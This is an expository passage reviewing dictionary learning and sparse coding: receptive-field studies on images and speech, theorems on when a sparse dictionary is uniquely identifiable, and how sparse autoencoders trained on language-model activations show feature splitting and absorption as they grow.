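Photographs might be a special case, so a similar experiment on sound is useful. Carlson, Ming and DeWeese (2012), in *Sparse Codes for Speech Predict Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields in the Inferior Colliculus*, trained dictionaries on spectrograms, which show the power at each frequency over time. They cut recorded speech into 216-millisecond segments and used principal components analysis to reduce each segment from 6,400 numbers to 200. Their dictionaries had 100, 200, 400 or 800 atoms, which is half, one, two or four times the number of remaining dimensions.

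The 100-atom dictionary already contained several types of atom. Some were harmonic stacks, the parallel frequency bands of a voiced sound. Others responded to the onset of a sound or to formants, the shifting resonances of the vocal tract. The most frequently used atoms were small checkerboards of excitation and suppression.

Examples of these types reappeared in the larger dictionaries, along with new types. The 800-atom dictionary had harmonic stacks flanked by suppressed stacks, larger checkerboards, and broadband checkerboards that continued for many cycles. Larger speech dictionaries therefore seem to add types while keeping the old ones, a smaller change than the break-up of the Gabor cluster in images.

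This evidence concerns types of atoms, which Carlson and colleagues identified by appearance. A harmonic stack for a low voice and one for a high voice belong to the same type but may have little overlap as vectors, so the types can persist while the atoms change. The boundaries between types also became less clear as the dictionary grew. When ranked by how often the code used them, the types in the 100-atom dictionary separated into fairly distinct levels. In the 800-atom dictionary, those levels were much less distinct, and more intermediate shapes appeared.

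The form of sparsity mattered less for speech than Rehn and Sommer's argument suggests. Carlson and colleagues obtained similar atoms whether they limited the number of active atoms or the sum of their weights. The number of atoms and the preprocessing of the sound had larger effects. When they replaced the spectrogram with a simple model of the cochlea, the half-complete dictionary learned mostly smooth, plain shapes, while a complete dictionary, with twice as many atoms, learned more diverse ones. Variety can therefore increase well before a dictionary has ten times, or even twice, as many atoms as input dimensions.

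Many of the speech atoms resembled receptive fields recorded in the inferior colliculus, an auditory centre in the midbrain, and in the auditory thalamus and cortex. The fourfold dictionary also had a trade-off between time and frequency resolution similar to the one in the inferior colliculus. But the comparison of individual shapes relied on selected examples from gerbils, cats, bats and rats. The larger dictionaries also contained types with no known biological counterpart, including the long broadband checkerboard. Carlson and colleagues suggested that physiologists may have missed such cells because they usually test neurons with sounds near their preferred frequencies. The unmatched atoms could equally be products of the model, and only new recordings could distinguish these possibilities.

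### What a better fit to neurons supports

These matches with neurons are evidence for richer dictionaries. The models learned from photographs or speech and were not fitted to neural recordings, and Carlson and colleagues chose among only about eight combinations of settings. Such models would be unlikely to reproduce several unusual receptive-field shapes by accident.

Width and length in cycles, like the population measures in the earlier image studies, stay the same when receptive fields shift or rotate, so the evidence does not extend to individual atoms. Carlson and colleagues similarly note that their model predicts which receptive fields should occur in a population, but not which neuron should have which one.

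*Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding, independent component analysis and several models of synaptic plasticity can all be written as versions of one learning rule. A broad class of these rules produces orientation-selective receptive fields from natural images, so finding such fields is weak evidence that a particular rule or dictionary is correct.

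Predicting how neurons respond is a harder test than matching the shapes of their receptive fields. In *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2019) used recordings of 1,413 macaque V1 neurons, taken as the animals viewed thousands of bars, curves, corners and crosses. They compared prediction models built on Gabor functions with models built on more complex patterns learned from natural images by sparse coding. The models with learned patterns predicted responses better, especially for neurons that prefer complex shapes.

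This supports a diverse dictionary more strongly than a plot of widths and lengths does, but it also shows that diversity has limits. Wu and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16 to 256 patterns and found that, past a certain size, additional patterns were increasingly redundant. In one of their models, they took 64 learned patterns and added copies rotated in hand-chosen steps of 45 degrees, for a total of 512. Predictions were substantially worse without the rotated copies, so predicting the neurons well required orientations that the 64 learned patterns lacked.

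## When theory guarantees a unique dictionary

The image studies did not match atoms between dictionary sizes, so they do not show whether the data determine each atom. Mathematicians have answered this question for an idealized case, in which every input is a weighted sum of a few atoms from one fixed dictionary. The atoms in that dictionary are called the true atoms, or ground-truth features. The dictionary is identifiable if the inputs alone determine it, apart from the order and scale of its atoms.

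### The classical theorem

Suppose every input is x = Dz, where D has m atoms and z has at most k non-zero weights. The set of atoms with non-zero weights is the support of the code. Recovering both D and the codes is hopeless if two different codes can produce the same input, so the theorem begins by ruling this out:

Dz = Dz′ only if z = z′, for all codes with at most k non-zero weights

This is the spark condition. The difference z − z′ can have up to 2k non-zero weights, so every set of 2k atoms must be linearly independent, meaning that no atom in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The earlier dictionary of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 meets this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2.

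Now suppose that D satisfies the spark condition and that the inputs include enough examples of every possible support. If another dictionary B also has m atoms and rebuilds every input exactly with at most k weights, then

D = BPΛ

where P reorders the atoms and Λ rescales them, as before. B therefore contains the same atoms as D, and its codes match in the same way.

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a version of this in 2006. Hillar and Sommer (2011) report in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that this version also assumed that B satisfies the spark condition and that the codes for B are as varied as the codes for D. Their own theorem drops both assumptions, so it covers any B with m atoms that fits the data with k-sparse codes.

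These proofs require a very large number of inputs. With m atoms there are (m choose k) supports of size k. If the weights are random, k + 1 inputs from each support are enough to identify a given D with probability one. Hillar and Sommer also constructed a single set of k · (m choose k)² codes that works for every D satisfying the spark condition. For 70 atoms and k = 3, there are 54,740 supports, so the first result needs about 219,000 inputs and the second about 9 billion. Both counts are sufficient, and Hillar and Sommer note that experiments succeed with fewer inputs.

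In the simplest case, k = 1, every input lies on a line through one of the true atoms. B must have an atom on each of the m lines and has only m atoms, so it has exactly one on each.

For k = 2, the inputs from one support lie in the plane spanned by two true atoms. B has finitely many pairs of atoms, so with enough inputs from that plane, two inputs that point in different directions must use the same pair. That pair therefore spans the plane. Distinct true pairs span distinct planes, and B has as many pairs as D, so every pair in B corresponds to a true pair.

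Each atom b in B lies in the plane spanned by any pair that contains it, and that plane is also spanned by a pair of true atoms. By the spark condition, two such planes can meet in a line only if their true pairs share an atom, which then lies on that line. Two pairs that contain b span planes that meet in the line through b, so b is a rescaled true atom. For larger k, the same step reduces sets of k atoms to sets of k − 1, and repeating it reduces them to single atoms.

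Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment on photographs that fits the theorem. Researchers randomly mixed the 256 pixels of each patch into 128 numbers, then trained a dictionary on the mixed data. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the familiar Gabor functions, as expected if the mixed data still determine the codes.

### Dictionaries with more atoms than the truth

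The proof relies on B having the same number of atoms as D. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) relaxes this requirement and also allows noise. Suppose a learned dictionary can reconstruct every noiseless input Dz to within ε using k-sparse codes. If ε is small enough, each true atom that the theorem covers has a learned counterpart within C·ε, after rescaling. The constant C depends on D and the codes, and is large when different supports span nearly parallel subspaces.

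Garfinkle and Hillar also reduced the number of supports the data must contain. They require that each atom appear in the same number of supports, r, and that those supports have only that atom in common. For example, 100 atoms can be arranged in a ten-by-ten grid, with each row and each column as a support. Each support then contains k = 10 atoms, and each atom appears in r = 2 supports, its row and its column, which share only that atom. This takes 20 supports instead of all 17 trillion or so possible supports of that size, although the theorem still requires an enormous number of inputs from each.

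If the learned dictionary has m′ atoms, the theorem guarantees that it contains at least

m − (r − 1)(m′ − m)

of the true atoms, provided that m′(r − 1) < mr. In the grid example, a learned dictionary of 110 atoms must contain at least 90 of the 100 true ones. The guarantee disappears at 200.

True atoms really can go missing in this way. Suppose there are four independent atoms, a, b, c and d, and the inputs mix a with b, a with c, b with d, or c with d. A dictionary with one extra atom could consist of

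a + b, a + c, b, c and d

The input 2a + 3b is then 2(a + b) + b, which still uses two atoms. Mixtures of a and c use a + c and c, and the other inputs keep their old codes. The new dictionary fits perfectly but no longer contains a. Two atoms tied to particular combinations have replaced one general atom, much as in feature splitting. The formula guarantees three true atoms here, and exactly three remain. If some inputs also mixed a with d, these five atoms would no longer be enough, so more varied combinations make the true atoms harder to replace.

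When k is 2 or more, r must be at least 2, because a single support cannot isolate one of its atoms. The guarantee therefore never extends to a dictionary of twice the true size or more. The theorem also shows that no dictionary with fewer than m atoms can fit the data this closely. Peng and colleagues' theorems address what such a smaller dictionary would learn, which this theorem does not describe.

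### Whether training finds the best dictionary

All of these theorems apply to dictionaries that already fit the data, and they don't guarantee that training will produce one. The training loss usually has many local minima, where no small change to the dictionary lowers the loss but a very different dictionary would. Hillar and Sommer left the question of convergence open.

Sulam, You and Zhu (2020), in *Recovery and Generalization in Over-Realized Dictionary Learning*, found that a dictionary larger than the truth can make training more successful. They generated noiseless inputs from 70 random atoms in 50 dimensions, using three atoms per input, and trained dictionaries of 70 to 500 atoms on 300 of these inputs. To measure recovery, they took each true atom, found the closest learned atom b, and averaged the squared distance:

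(1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ min(‖dᵢ − bⱼ‖², ‖dᵢ + bⱼ‖²)

Here dᵢ and bⱼ have length one. The measure is zero if every true atom has an exact counterpart, whatever else the learned dictionary contains.

A dictionary of 70 atoms can fit this data perfectly, but training at that size did not find one. Over a range of larger sizes, both the error on new inputs and the distance to the true atoms fell. At still larger sizes, 300 inputs were too few to train the dictionary, and the error on new inputs rose again.

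A larger dictionary has more chances to land near a true atom, and the measure does not penalize surplus atoms, but this is unlikely to be the whole reason it does better. In a further experiment, Sulam and colleagues trained 100 atoms on 500 inputs and found that each learned atom was either very close to a true atom or clearly far from all of them. The close ones were used much more often. Keeping only the 70 most used atoms gave a dictionary of the correct size that was still closer to the true one than a dictionary trained with 70 atoms from the start.

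They also proved an upper bound on the distance, which is the sum of the training error and a term that grows roughly as √(nm′ log N / N), where N is the number of inputs and n their dimension. A larger dictionary can lower the training error but needs more data to keep the second term small. The bound is loose for inputs with several atoms because it uses the error from rebuilding each input with a single atom, with a correction for the rest.

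The improvement may occur because a larger set of starting atoms is more likely to include some near the true atoms. Sulam and colleagues tested this by retraining with only the starting atoms that had led to the 70 they kept. The results were worse, so the surplus atoms seem to help during training as well.

The experiment also suggests a way to estimate the true size of a dictionary when it is unknown. The number of inputs using the least-used atom dropped sharply once the dictionary exceeded 70 atoms. This might work on real data, but only if the data have a definite number of atoms.

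The advantage of a larger dictionary shrank as Sulam and colleagues added noise. In *Hiding Data Helps*, Chidambaram, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that with noise, a large enough dictionary can reconstruct the inputs better than the true one while missing true atoms. This holds even with unlimited data, a perfect search for the best codes, and an arbitrarily strong signal. They build such a dictionary from close approximations to every combination of two true atoms. A code with k of these can represent as much as one with 2k true atoms, and the spare capacity fits noise.

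This construction shows that low reconstruction error does not prove recovery of the true atoms. It does not show that the best large dictionary must lack them, since adding them to the constructed dictionary could not increase its error. When the weights are bounded, the construction needs on the order of m²n atoms. For the 70 atoms in 50 dimensions above, that is 245,000 before any constant factor, so the result does not conflict with the gains Sulam and colleagues saw with up to 500 atoms.

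Chidambaram and colleagues propose computing each code from some of the input's coordinates and measuring the error on the others. Fitting noise in the coordinates used for the code then does not reduce that error, because the noise in the others is independent. In their experiments, this method recovered the true atoms better than ordinary training, especially when the dictionary was much too large.

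### Starting points and simple encoders

Recovery also depends on how the algorithm computes the atoms' weights. *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference* (Livezey, Bujan and Sommer, 2018) compared sparse coding with independent component analysis (ICA), which computes each weight as a linear function of the input. On artificial data in 32 dimensions with 12 atoms per input, all the methods recovered a twofold overcomplete dictionary well at their best settings. As overcompleteness increased, every version of ICA eventually failed, while sparse coding kept succeeding. In sparse coding, atoms compete to represent the same input, which also discourages duplicate atoms.

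Overcomplete ICA has no such competition, so it needs an added penalty to keep atoms apart. Livezey and colleagues showed that one common choice, the sum of squared cosines between atoms, does not do this. With two pairs of perpendicular atoms in a plane, rotating one pair by an angle θ leaves the penalty unchanged because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so two identical pairs score as well as two well-separated ones. When the atoms started as near-duplicates, minimizing this penalty left them that way. From random starting points, far fewer pairs ended up nearly parallel. These solutions are all global minima, so a dictionary can depend on its starting point even when training has reached the lowest possible penalty.

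The usual SAE encoder is also close to linear, apart from the step that makes the code sparse. Nelson and colleagues generated noiseless data from 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with signed weights from different seeds. Matched atoms from two runs had an average cosine of 0.933 with the usual encoder and 0.999 with an encoder that refined its code over five steps. The reconstruction error also fell almost to zero with the second encoder. The data were therefore sufficient to determine the dictionary, but the simpler encoder kept training from finding it.

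### Two atoms that always occur together

Better training cannot help if the data leave the atoms undetermined. Suppose two true atoms, d₁ and d₂, always occur together, but with strengths s and t that vary independently. Their contribution to each input is

s·d₁ + t·d₂

Over many inputs, these contributions fill the plane that the two atoms span. Any other two directions that span the plane can produce the same contributions, usually also with two non-zero weights. For example, the atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) can be replaced by the rotated pair (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The input (3, 1) has weights 3 and 1 in the original atoms and about 2.83 and 1.41 in the rotated ones. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, so counting active atoms cannot distinguish the pairs, and only the plane is determined.

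An input that contains d₁ without d₂ would distinguish the pairs, because the rotated pair needs two weights to express d₁ alone. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on supports, which the grid satisfies, fails here because every support containing d₁ also contains d₂. Nelson and colleagues similarly assume that no two atoms always occur together. If s and t always stayed in proportion, the data would determine even less, and a single atom, the sum of d₁ and d₂ in that proportion, could replace both.

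Other information about the weights can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. If s and t are independent and non-Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can look for the directions whose weights are independent. If the weights are Gaussian, some rotated pairs of directions also have independent weights, so the ambiguity remains.

Most SAEs restrict weights to be non-negative, which rules out some alternative dictionaries. If s and t are always positive, the contributions fill the wedge between d₁ and d₂, and the learned atoms have to enclose that wedge. The rotated pair above no longer works, but a pair slightly further apart than the true atoms does. If all atoms have length one, an L1 penalty is lowest for the narrowest enclosing wedge, which is the one between the true atoms. TopK without such a penalty does not single out the true atoms in this way.

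A cosine test at the usual threshold could miss the failure, because each rotated atom in the example has an absolute cosine of about 0.71 with each true atom.

### Checking the assumptions on real data

The theorems can be useful even when nobody knows the true dictionary because, as Garfinkle and Hillar point out, a learned dictionary and its codes can take the place of D and z. If they meet the assumptions, any other dictionary of the same size that fits the data as closely, with the same limit on active atoms, must agree with them to within the theorem's error bound. The assumptions are exact or nearly exact sparsity, a known k, varied combinations of atoms, and atoms that are far enough from parallel.

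Researchers can measure how closely a sparse code fits photographs or network activations. They have more trouble telling whether an error like the 10% left by the 1996 image codes is small enough, because the constants in Garfinkle and Hillar's bound take exponentially long to compute in general. Livezey and colleagues doubt that natural image patches come from such a simple model. For a language model, a small error would show that sparse codes describe its activations well, but not that the network builds them from a fixed list of atoms.

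Researchers choose k, the maximum number of atoms the code may use per input, and a good fit does not show that they chose correctly. Setting k too high can destroy uniqueness. If each input contains only a or only b, but the code may use two atoms, then a dictionary of a + b and a − b reconstructs every input as well as a dictionary of a and b.

Researchers can partly check whether atoms appear in varied combinations by searching the learned codes for latents that always fire together. This would expose the two-atom failure, because the rotated atoms also always co-occur. No dataset could cover all the supports, since an SAE with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 has about 10⁹⁶ of them. Even Garfinkle and Hillar's version needs more than 10⁹⁶ inputs per support. Yet Nelson and colleagues' artificial data had these dimensions, and about 80 million inputs were enough to produce nearly identical dictionaries.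 Having fewer inputs than the theory requires is therefore only weak evidence against uniqueness.

The usual measure of how parallel the atoms are is coherence, written μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two different atoms. It is easy to compute for any learned dictionary. A traditional guarantee for finding the correct code, which Sulam and colleagues cite, requires

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

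This condition is too strict for typical SAEs. Under the Welch bound, a dictionary of m atoms in n dimensions has a coherence of at least √((m − n)/(n(m − 1))). For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions that is about 0.033, which limits k to 15, so no dictionary of that size can meet the condition at k = 40.

The restricted isometry property is less demanding. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

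for every z with at most a given number of non-zero weights. In other words, small sets of atoms must behave almost as if they were perpendicular. If this holds for 2k weights with δ below 1, the spark condition follows. Many random dictionaries have the property with high probability, but verifying it for a particular dictionary means checking an astronomical number of sets of atoms. Even deciding whether the spark condition holds is NP-hard. Nelson and colleagues therefore measure an approximate version, using sets of atoms suggested by the SAE's own codes for real activations.

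Livezey and colleagues measured the angles between atoms in twofold overcomplete dictionaries learned from 8×8 patches of photographs. ICA learned near-duplicate atoms with the faulty squared-cosine cost. The other costs kept the atoms further apart, although the atoms' positions, orientations and scales looked similar in all the dictionaries. A better cost can remove these accidental duplicates, but if edges in natural images form a continuous family, a larger dictionary samples that family more finely. Neighbouring atoms then become more nearly parallel, which makes the conditions for uniqueness harder to meet.

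## Feature splitting as autoencoders grow

The uniqueness theorems assume that the data have a definite list of true atoms. Researchers who first applied SAEs to language models hoped the same was true of activations. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction and only a few are active at once, an arrangement called superposition. If these features form a definite list, a large enough SAE might recover all of them, and adding more atoms would change nothing important.

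### Counting features by agreement between sizes

Because nobody knew how many atoms a dictionary needed, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed estimating the number from agreement between dictionaries in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They reasoned that there is only one correct dictionary and many incorrect ones, so separately trained dictionaries should agree most when both contain the true features. To measure agreement, they found each smaller-dictionary atom's highest cosine similarity to any atom in the larger dictionary, then averaged these values.

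Suppose there are 512 true features. Two dictionaries of 512 atoms should both learn all of them, which gives the highest possible average. If one dictionary has only 256 atoms, each atom may blend several features, which lowers the average. If the smaller dictionary has 512 atoms and the larger has 1,024, the larger one's surplus atoms should mostly stop firing. They don't lower the average, because it is taken over the smaller dictionary's atoms. If both have more than 512, the smaller one also contains surplus atoms that did not learn a true feature, and the average falls again. The average should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary has as many atoms as there are true features.

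The peak appeared as expected on artificial data with 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, about five active per input. Dictionaries up to eight times too large recovered nearly all the true features. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced this part of the work.

But this reasoning has a gap, because a dictionary with too few atoms might learn only the most common features, as Sharkey and colleagues mention. If it learned 256 of them exactly, each would have a perfect match in a larger dictionary, and the average would be as high as it is at the true size.

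The test was inconclusive on activations from a real network, a small six-layer language model. The average never rose above about 0.4, so dictionaries of different sizes had learned largely different atoms. A faint band of higher agreement extended to the largest dictionaries, which had about 100,000 atoms, and may have continued beyond them. Sharkey and colleagues suggested, with many caveats, that the model had over 100,000 features.

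Sharkey later regretted publishing that number. He strongly suspected that the group hadn't trained the SAEs for long enough. The group had also divided the L1 penalty by the number of atoms, which weakened the pressure towards sparsity as the dictionary grew.

They then tried a much smaller model, with 64 dimensions in the layer they studied. Its results looked more like those from artificial data, and they very tentatively estimated 512 to 1,024 features. *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, lists a random sample of 31 latents. One responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr". The labels describe six others as definitely or possibly polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things.

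### One base64 latent becomes three

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512-dimensional activations. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. In one series of runs, they increased the dictionary size while keeping the L1 coefficient fixed.

Their best-known example concerns base64, a way of writing binary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The 512-atom dictionary had one base64 latent, which seemed to fire on every token of base64 text. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads, often a piece of a word.) The 4,096-atom dictionary had three base64 latents, and the 16,384-atom dictionary had many more.

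One of the three latents fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third had no obvious rule until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. The third latent's top examples contained strings that decode to ordinary text, unlike those of the other two. Together, the three latents seemed to cover the same tokens as the original one. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting.

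The narrower latents in larger dictionaries also had more specific effects on the model's predictions. In the 512-atom dictionary, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose made words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In the 16,384-atom dictionary, a latent for "the" in machine learning text made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". The SAE's training did not use the model's predictions, so these effects are independent evidence that the narrower latents capture something relevant to the network.

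Latents at one dictionary size could both divide and merge to form those at the next, so splitting did not always produce a tree. Bricken and colleagues nonetheless conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of true features. Related features would cluster in similar directions, and a smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with fewer, less specific latents. On this view, the exact dictionary size matters less, because a small dictionary usefully summarizes a larger one.

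They also looked for the same latents in a second model trained from a different seed. The median latent in the 4,096-atom dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model's dictionary, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. They suggested that some of the poor matches might be different splits of the same feature.

### Absorption

A related effect can occur within a single SAE. Suppose one latent responds to words that start with S and another to the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but the general latent may not. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) named this effect absorption. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reports that Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss when the specific feature (the child) occurs only when the general feature (the parent) does.

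Counting active latents shows why. Suppose 100 words in a text start with S, and ten of them are "short". The parent atom d₁ represents the initial S, and the child atom d₂ represents whatever else is distinctive about "short". The atoms are perpendicular unit vectors, and each contributes with strength 1. If each latent fires whenever its feature is present, the parent fires 100 times and the child ten times, for 110 activations.

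If the child atom instead points along d₁ + d₂, it can rebuild "short" alone, so the parent needs to fire only on the other 90 words and the total falls to 100 activations. The reconstruction is identical, but the L1 penalty falls from 110 to about 104 because each "short" now needs one weight of √2 instead of two weights of 1.

The general form of this rewriting is

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + βz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ − βd₁)

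which holds for any number β, since the two terms containing β cancel. The example uses β = −1. When the strengths are equal, the parent's weight becomes z₁ − z₂ = 0 and the child's atom becomes d₁ + d₂. Words without the child have z₂ = 0, so their codes stay the same. If the parent is sometimes stronger than the child, it still fires on those inputs, but more weakly.

This works only because the child never occurs without the parent. On an input with the child alone, the parent's weight would become −z₂, and SAE codes normally cannot be negative. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty to reduce, but absorption still frees one of its k latents to represent something else.

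Bricken and colleagues described a similar pattern in 2023. Their main latent for Arabic script failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), but a second latent specific to Arabic script fired on exactly those five. Anyone using the main latent to detect Arabic would have missed those tokens, although the SAE as a whole represented them.

### Why an optimal dictionary has no strict hierarchies

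Dorrell derives both splitting and absorption from conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. He minimizes squared error plus an L1 penalty, with non-negative weights and atoms of length one. He assumes every input gets its best code, which a one-pass encoder may fail to find. He also shows that the best solutions stay the same, apart from scaling, if atoms can have any length and the penalty multiplies each weight by the length of its atom. Templeton and colleagues used that version in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024).

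At an optimum, no small change to the dictionary and codes can lower the loss. One possible change is to add a small amount of absorption. For two latents whose atoms meet at an angle θ, this means changing the first latent's weight from z₁ to z₁ − εz₂ and the second atom from d₂ to d₂ + εd₁, where ε is a very small positive number. The reconstruction stays the same.

The first latent's average weight falls by ε · mean(z₂). The second atom grows longer by about ε · cos θ, which adds ε · cos θ · mean(z₂) to the penalty. The net saving is

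ε · (1 − cos θ) · mean(z₂)

which is positive unless the atoms point the same way.

However, some inputs may activate the second latent while the first is off, and there the new weight would be negative. Let M be the largest value that z₂ takes on such inputs. Adding εM to the first latent's weight on every input avoids negative values, and the decoder's constant term can cancel the effect on the reconstruction. The penalty then rises by εM. The dictionary can be optimal only if this cost is at least as large as the saving:

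(1 − cos θ) · mean(z₂) ≤ M

This is the main part of Dorrell's condition for a pair of latents. Reversing the change gives another limit, under which two latents that are never both off cannot have closely aligned atoms. The full condition covers changes to many latents at once, so a large set can violate it even if every pair satisfies it. When Dorrell trained two-atom dictionaries on artificial data with two known features, the latents mixed the features substantially only where the condition had predicted they would.

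If the second latent fires only while the first is active, M is zero, and the inequality fails unless the atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs and a "labrador" latent that fires only on labradors, even if the network represents both concepts and uses them separately.

Splitting avoids the problem. Suppose every dog in the data is a labrador, a poodle or a beagle. A dictionary that represents the general concept and each breed separately needs four latents and activates two per dog. A dictionary with three latents, each combining "dog" with one breed, reconstructs the data equally well and activates only one per dog. These three latents never fire together, and Dorrell shows that such mutually exclusive categories easily satisfy the condition, provided the data also contain enough inputs without dogs. A dictionary with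 room for only one dog latent naturally learns a broad one, which is why broad latents appear in small SAEs.

Absorption also produces mutually exclusive categories. If only labradors have their own latent, the dog latent can fire on every dog except labradors. Dorrell describes this as splitting with a leftover category.

He derives a similar condition for features that a dictionary leaves out. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, an optimal dog atom must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. The broad atom in a small SAE therefore mixes the parent feature with some of its children's directions. Its direction may also change when a larger SAE gives one of the children its own latent, which would lower its cosine similarity to the original atom.

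The pairwise condition applies much less strongly to loose hierarchies. Suppose the labrador latent fires on 1% of inputs, always with weight 1. The left side of the inequality is then at most 0.02. A single input with "labrador" but not "dog" raises M to 1, which is enough for the pair to pass.

### Why splitting need not stop

Bricken and colleagues' conjecture implies that splitting should end once the dictionary contains all the true features. Dorrell's analysis of very large dictionaries suggests that it could continue. Whenever an input activates two different atoms, a single atom in the direction of their weighted sum could reconstruct the input with a smaller L1 penalty, as the diagonal atom did in the earlier two-dimensional example.

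With unlimited atoms, the lowest loss therefore requires at most one active latent per input. Inputs can share an atom only if they lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant term, on what Dorrell calls a ray. Inputs close enough to the constant term need no latent. To test this, he trained a dictionary of 30 atoms on two-dimensional points arranged in a cross. It used only four atoms, one for each arm. A quantity that varies along a line has at most two rays, which could explain the opposed pairs of latents in trained SAEs.

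For data with richer variation, atoms keep splitting until the dictionary has a separate one for almost every input. An idealized dictionary of unlimited size therefore exists under this objective, but it amounts to a catalogue of the data. The catalogue would replace the true features even if the data really were sparse sums of them, because representing any two features that occur together with a single atom for the combination (a composed latent) would give a lower loss than representing them separately.

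The Conjecture experiment shows that this need not happen at moderate sizes. Its 512 features can form nearly 300 billion groups of five, each with endlessly varying strengths. A dictionary of 4,096 atoms could not cover them all, so reusing the true features was still the better strategy. Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary was also far from a complete catalogue, with only one atom for every 61,000 training inputs. The limit shows that the objective has no natural stopping point, but not how quickly a practical SAE departs from the true features. That also depends on the encoder and training, which Dorrell leaves out.

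### Applying the conditions to a trained SAE

Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, a collection of mostly English web pages. He ran the SAE on about 65,000 tokens from each of several datasets and compared every pair of latents that fired on more than 0.5% of tokens. On OpenWebText, about 3,700 latents passed this cutoff, giving 14 million ordered pairs, and none violated the pairwise condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% raised the number of pairs to 77 million, still without a violation.

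Most pairs of latents are unrelated and would pass under almost any theory. The cutoff also excludes the rarest latents, which are the most likely to be children in a hierarchy. A latent for the word "short" would fire on far fewer than one token in 500. Since a single exception can be enough for a pair to pass, the absence of violations is consistent with Dorrell's account but is only weak evidence for it.

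More informative results came from using the same SAE on data unlike its training data. It produced no violating pairs on English Wikipedia but did produce some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Dorrell also ran the original text through GPT-2 and applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers:

| Layer | Share of variance the SAE failed to reconstruct | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
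| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Violations are more common in earlier layers, but their number does not simply follow reconstruction quality. At layer 10, the SAE reconstructs its input less accurately than a constant guess would, yet only three pairs violate the condition.

All the violating pairs in the layer test were strict hierarchies, but not conceptual ones like dogs and labradors. Of the 22 pairs at layer 6, 18 had the same parent latent. At layer 8, this parent fired on 6% to 38% of tokens at each position near the start of a passage. At layer 6, it fired on every token at those positions, so other latents that were active only near the start fired only where the parent also did.

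The French and German violations arose in a similar way. Some latents responded to foreign words in English text, such as "résumé". On foreign text, they fired so widely that latents for ordinary grammar fired only alongside them. In English, one of those grammar latents fired without its supposed parent, a foreign-word latent, 2,115 of the 2,129 times it fired.

The condition on omitted features gave a similar result for SAEs of several sizes. None of the SAEs violated it on ordinary text in English, French or German. On code, the violations were clearest in the smallest SAE, where 18 of the 768 latents exceeded the limit by up to 1.9 times. In the 24,576-latent SAE, only four did, by at most 5%. Most of these latents had responded to formatting or fragments of characters in the training text, but fired mostly on blank space in code.

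These tests support using the conditions to detect when an SAE no longer suits its data. They do not directly show that the objective causes splitting during training, because Dorrell did not retrain the SAEs with a different objective.

### What a split shows about the network

The objective favours splitting whenever a parent has exclusive children, so when a larger SAE loses a broad latent, that is not evidence that the network lacks the broad concept. Dorrell argues that the network might well have a general direction for base64 and use it on every base64 token, even though the best large dictionary contains only latents for particular kinds of base64.

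The base64 split still indicates that the tokens' activations differ in direction, because if they all lay on one ray, three latents could reconstruct them no better than one. Bricken and colleagues found differences that also matter for prediction. The model's tokenizer joins adjacent digits, so in base64 text, a single-digit token is never followed by another digit. The digit latent therefore supports digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does.

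The number of pieces a broad category splits into is harder to attribute to the network. Activations within the category may vary continuously, as edges in natural images might. Each narrow latent may then correspond to a real difference in the activations, but with boundaries that depend on the dictionary's size. In later comments on the Conjecture report, Sharkey wrote that SAE features are probably too granular and that the directions an SAE can separate need not be the ones the network uses as units.

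Dorrell's account also predicts that once each of a parent feature's children has its own latent, an optimal dictionary should no longer have a parent latent that fires on all of them. If parent features return in larger dictionaries, that would need another explanation, such as imperfect training, a different sparsity rule, or children that sometimes occur without the parent.

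## Stitching and decomposing autoencoders of different sizes

The base64 latents show how one concept can change as a dictionary grows. To compare whole dictionaries, Leask and colleagues moved latents from one SAE into another and measured whether the reconstruction improved. They also trained a second kind of SAE on the learned atoms to see whether the atoms had parts. They concluded that small SAEs are incomplete and that the latents of large SAEs are often divisible.

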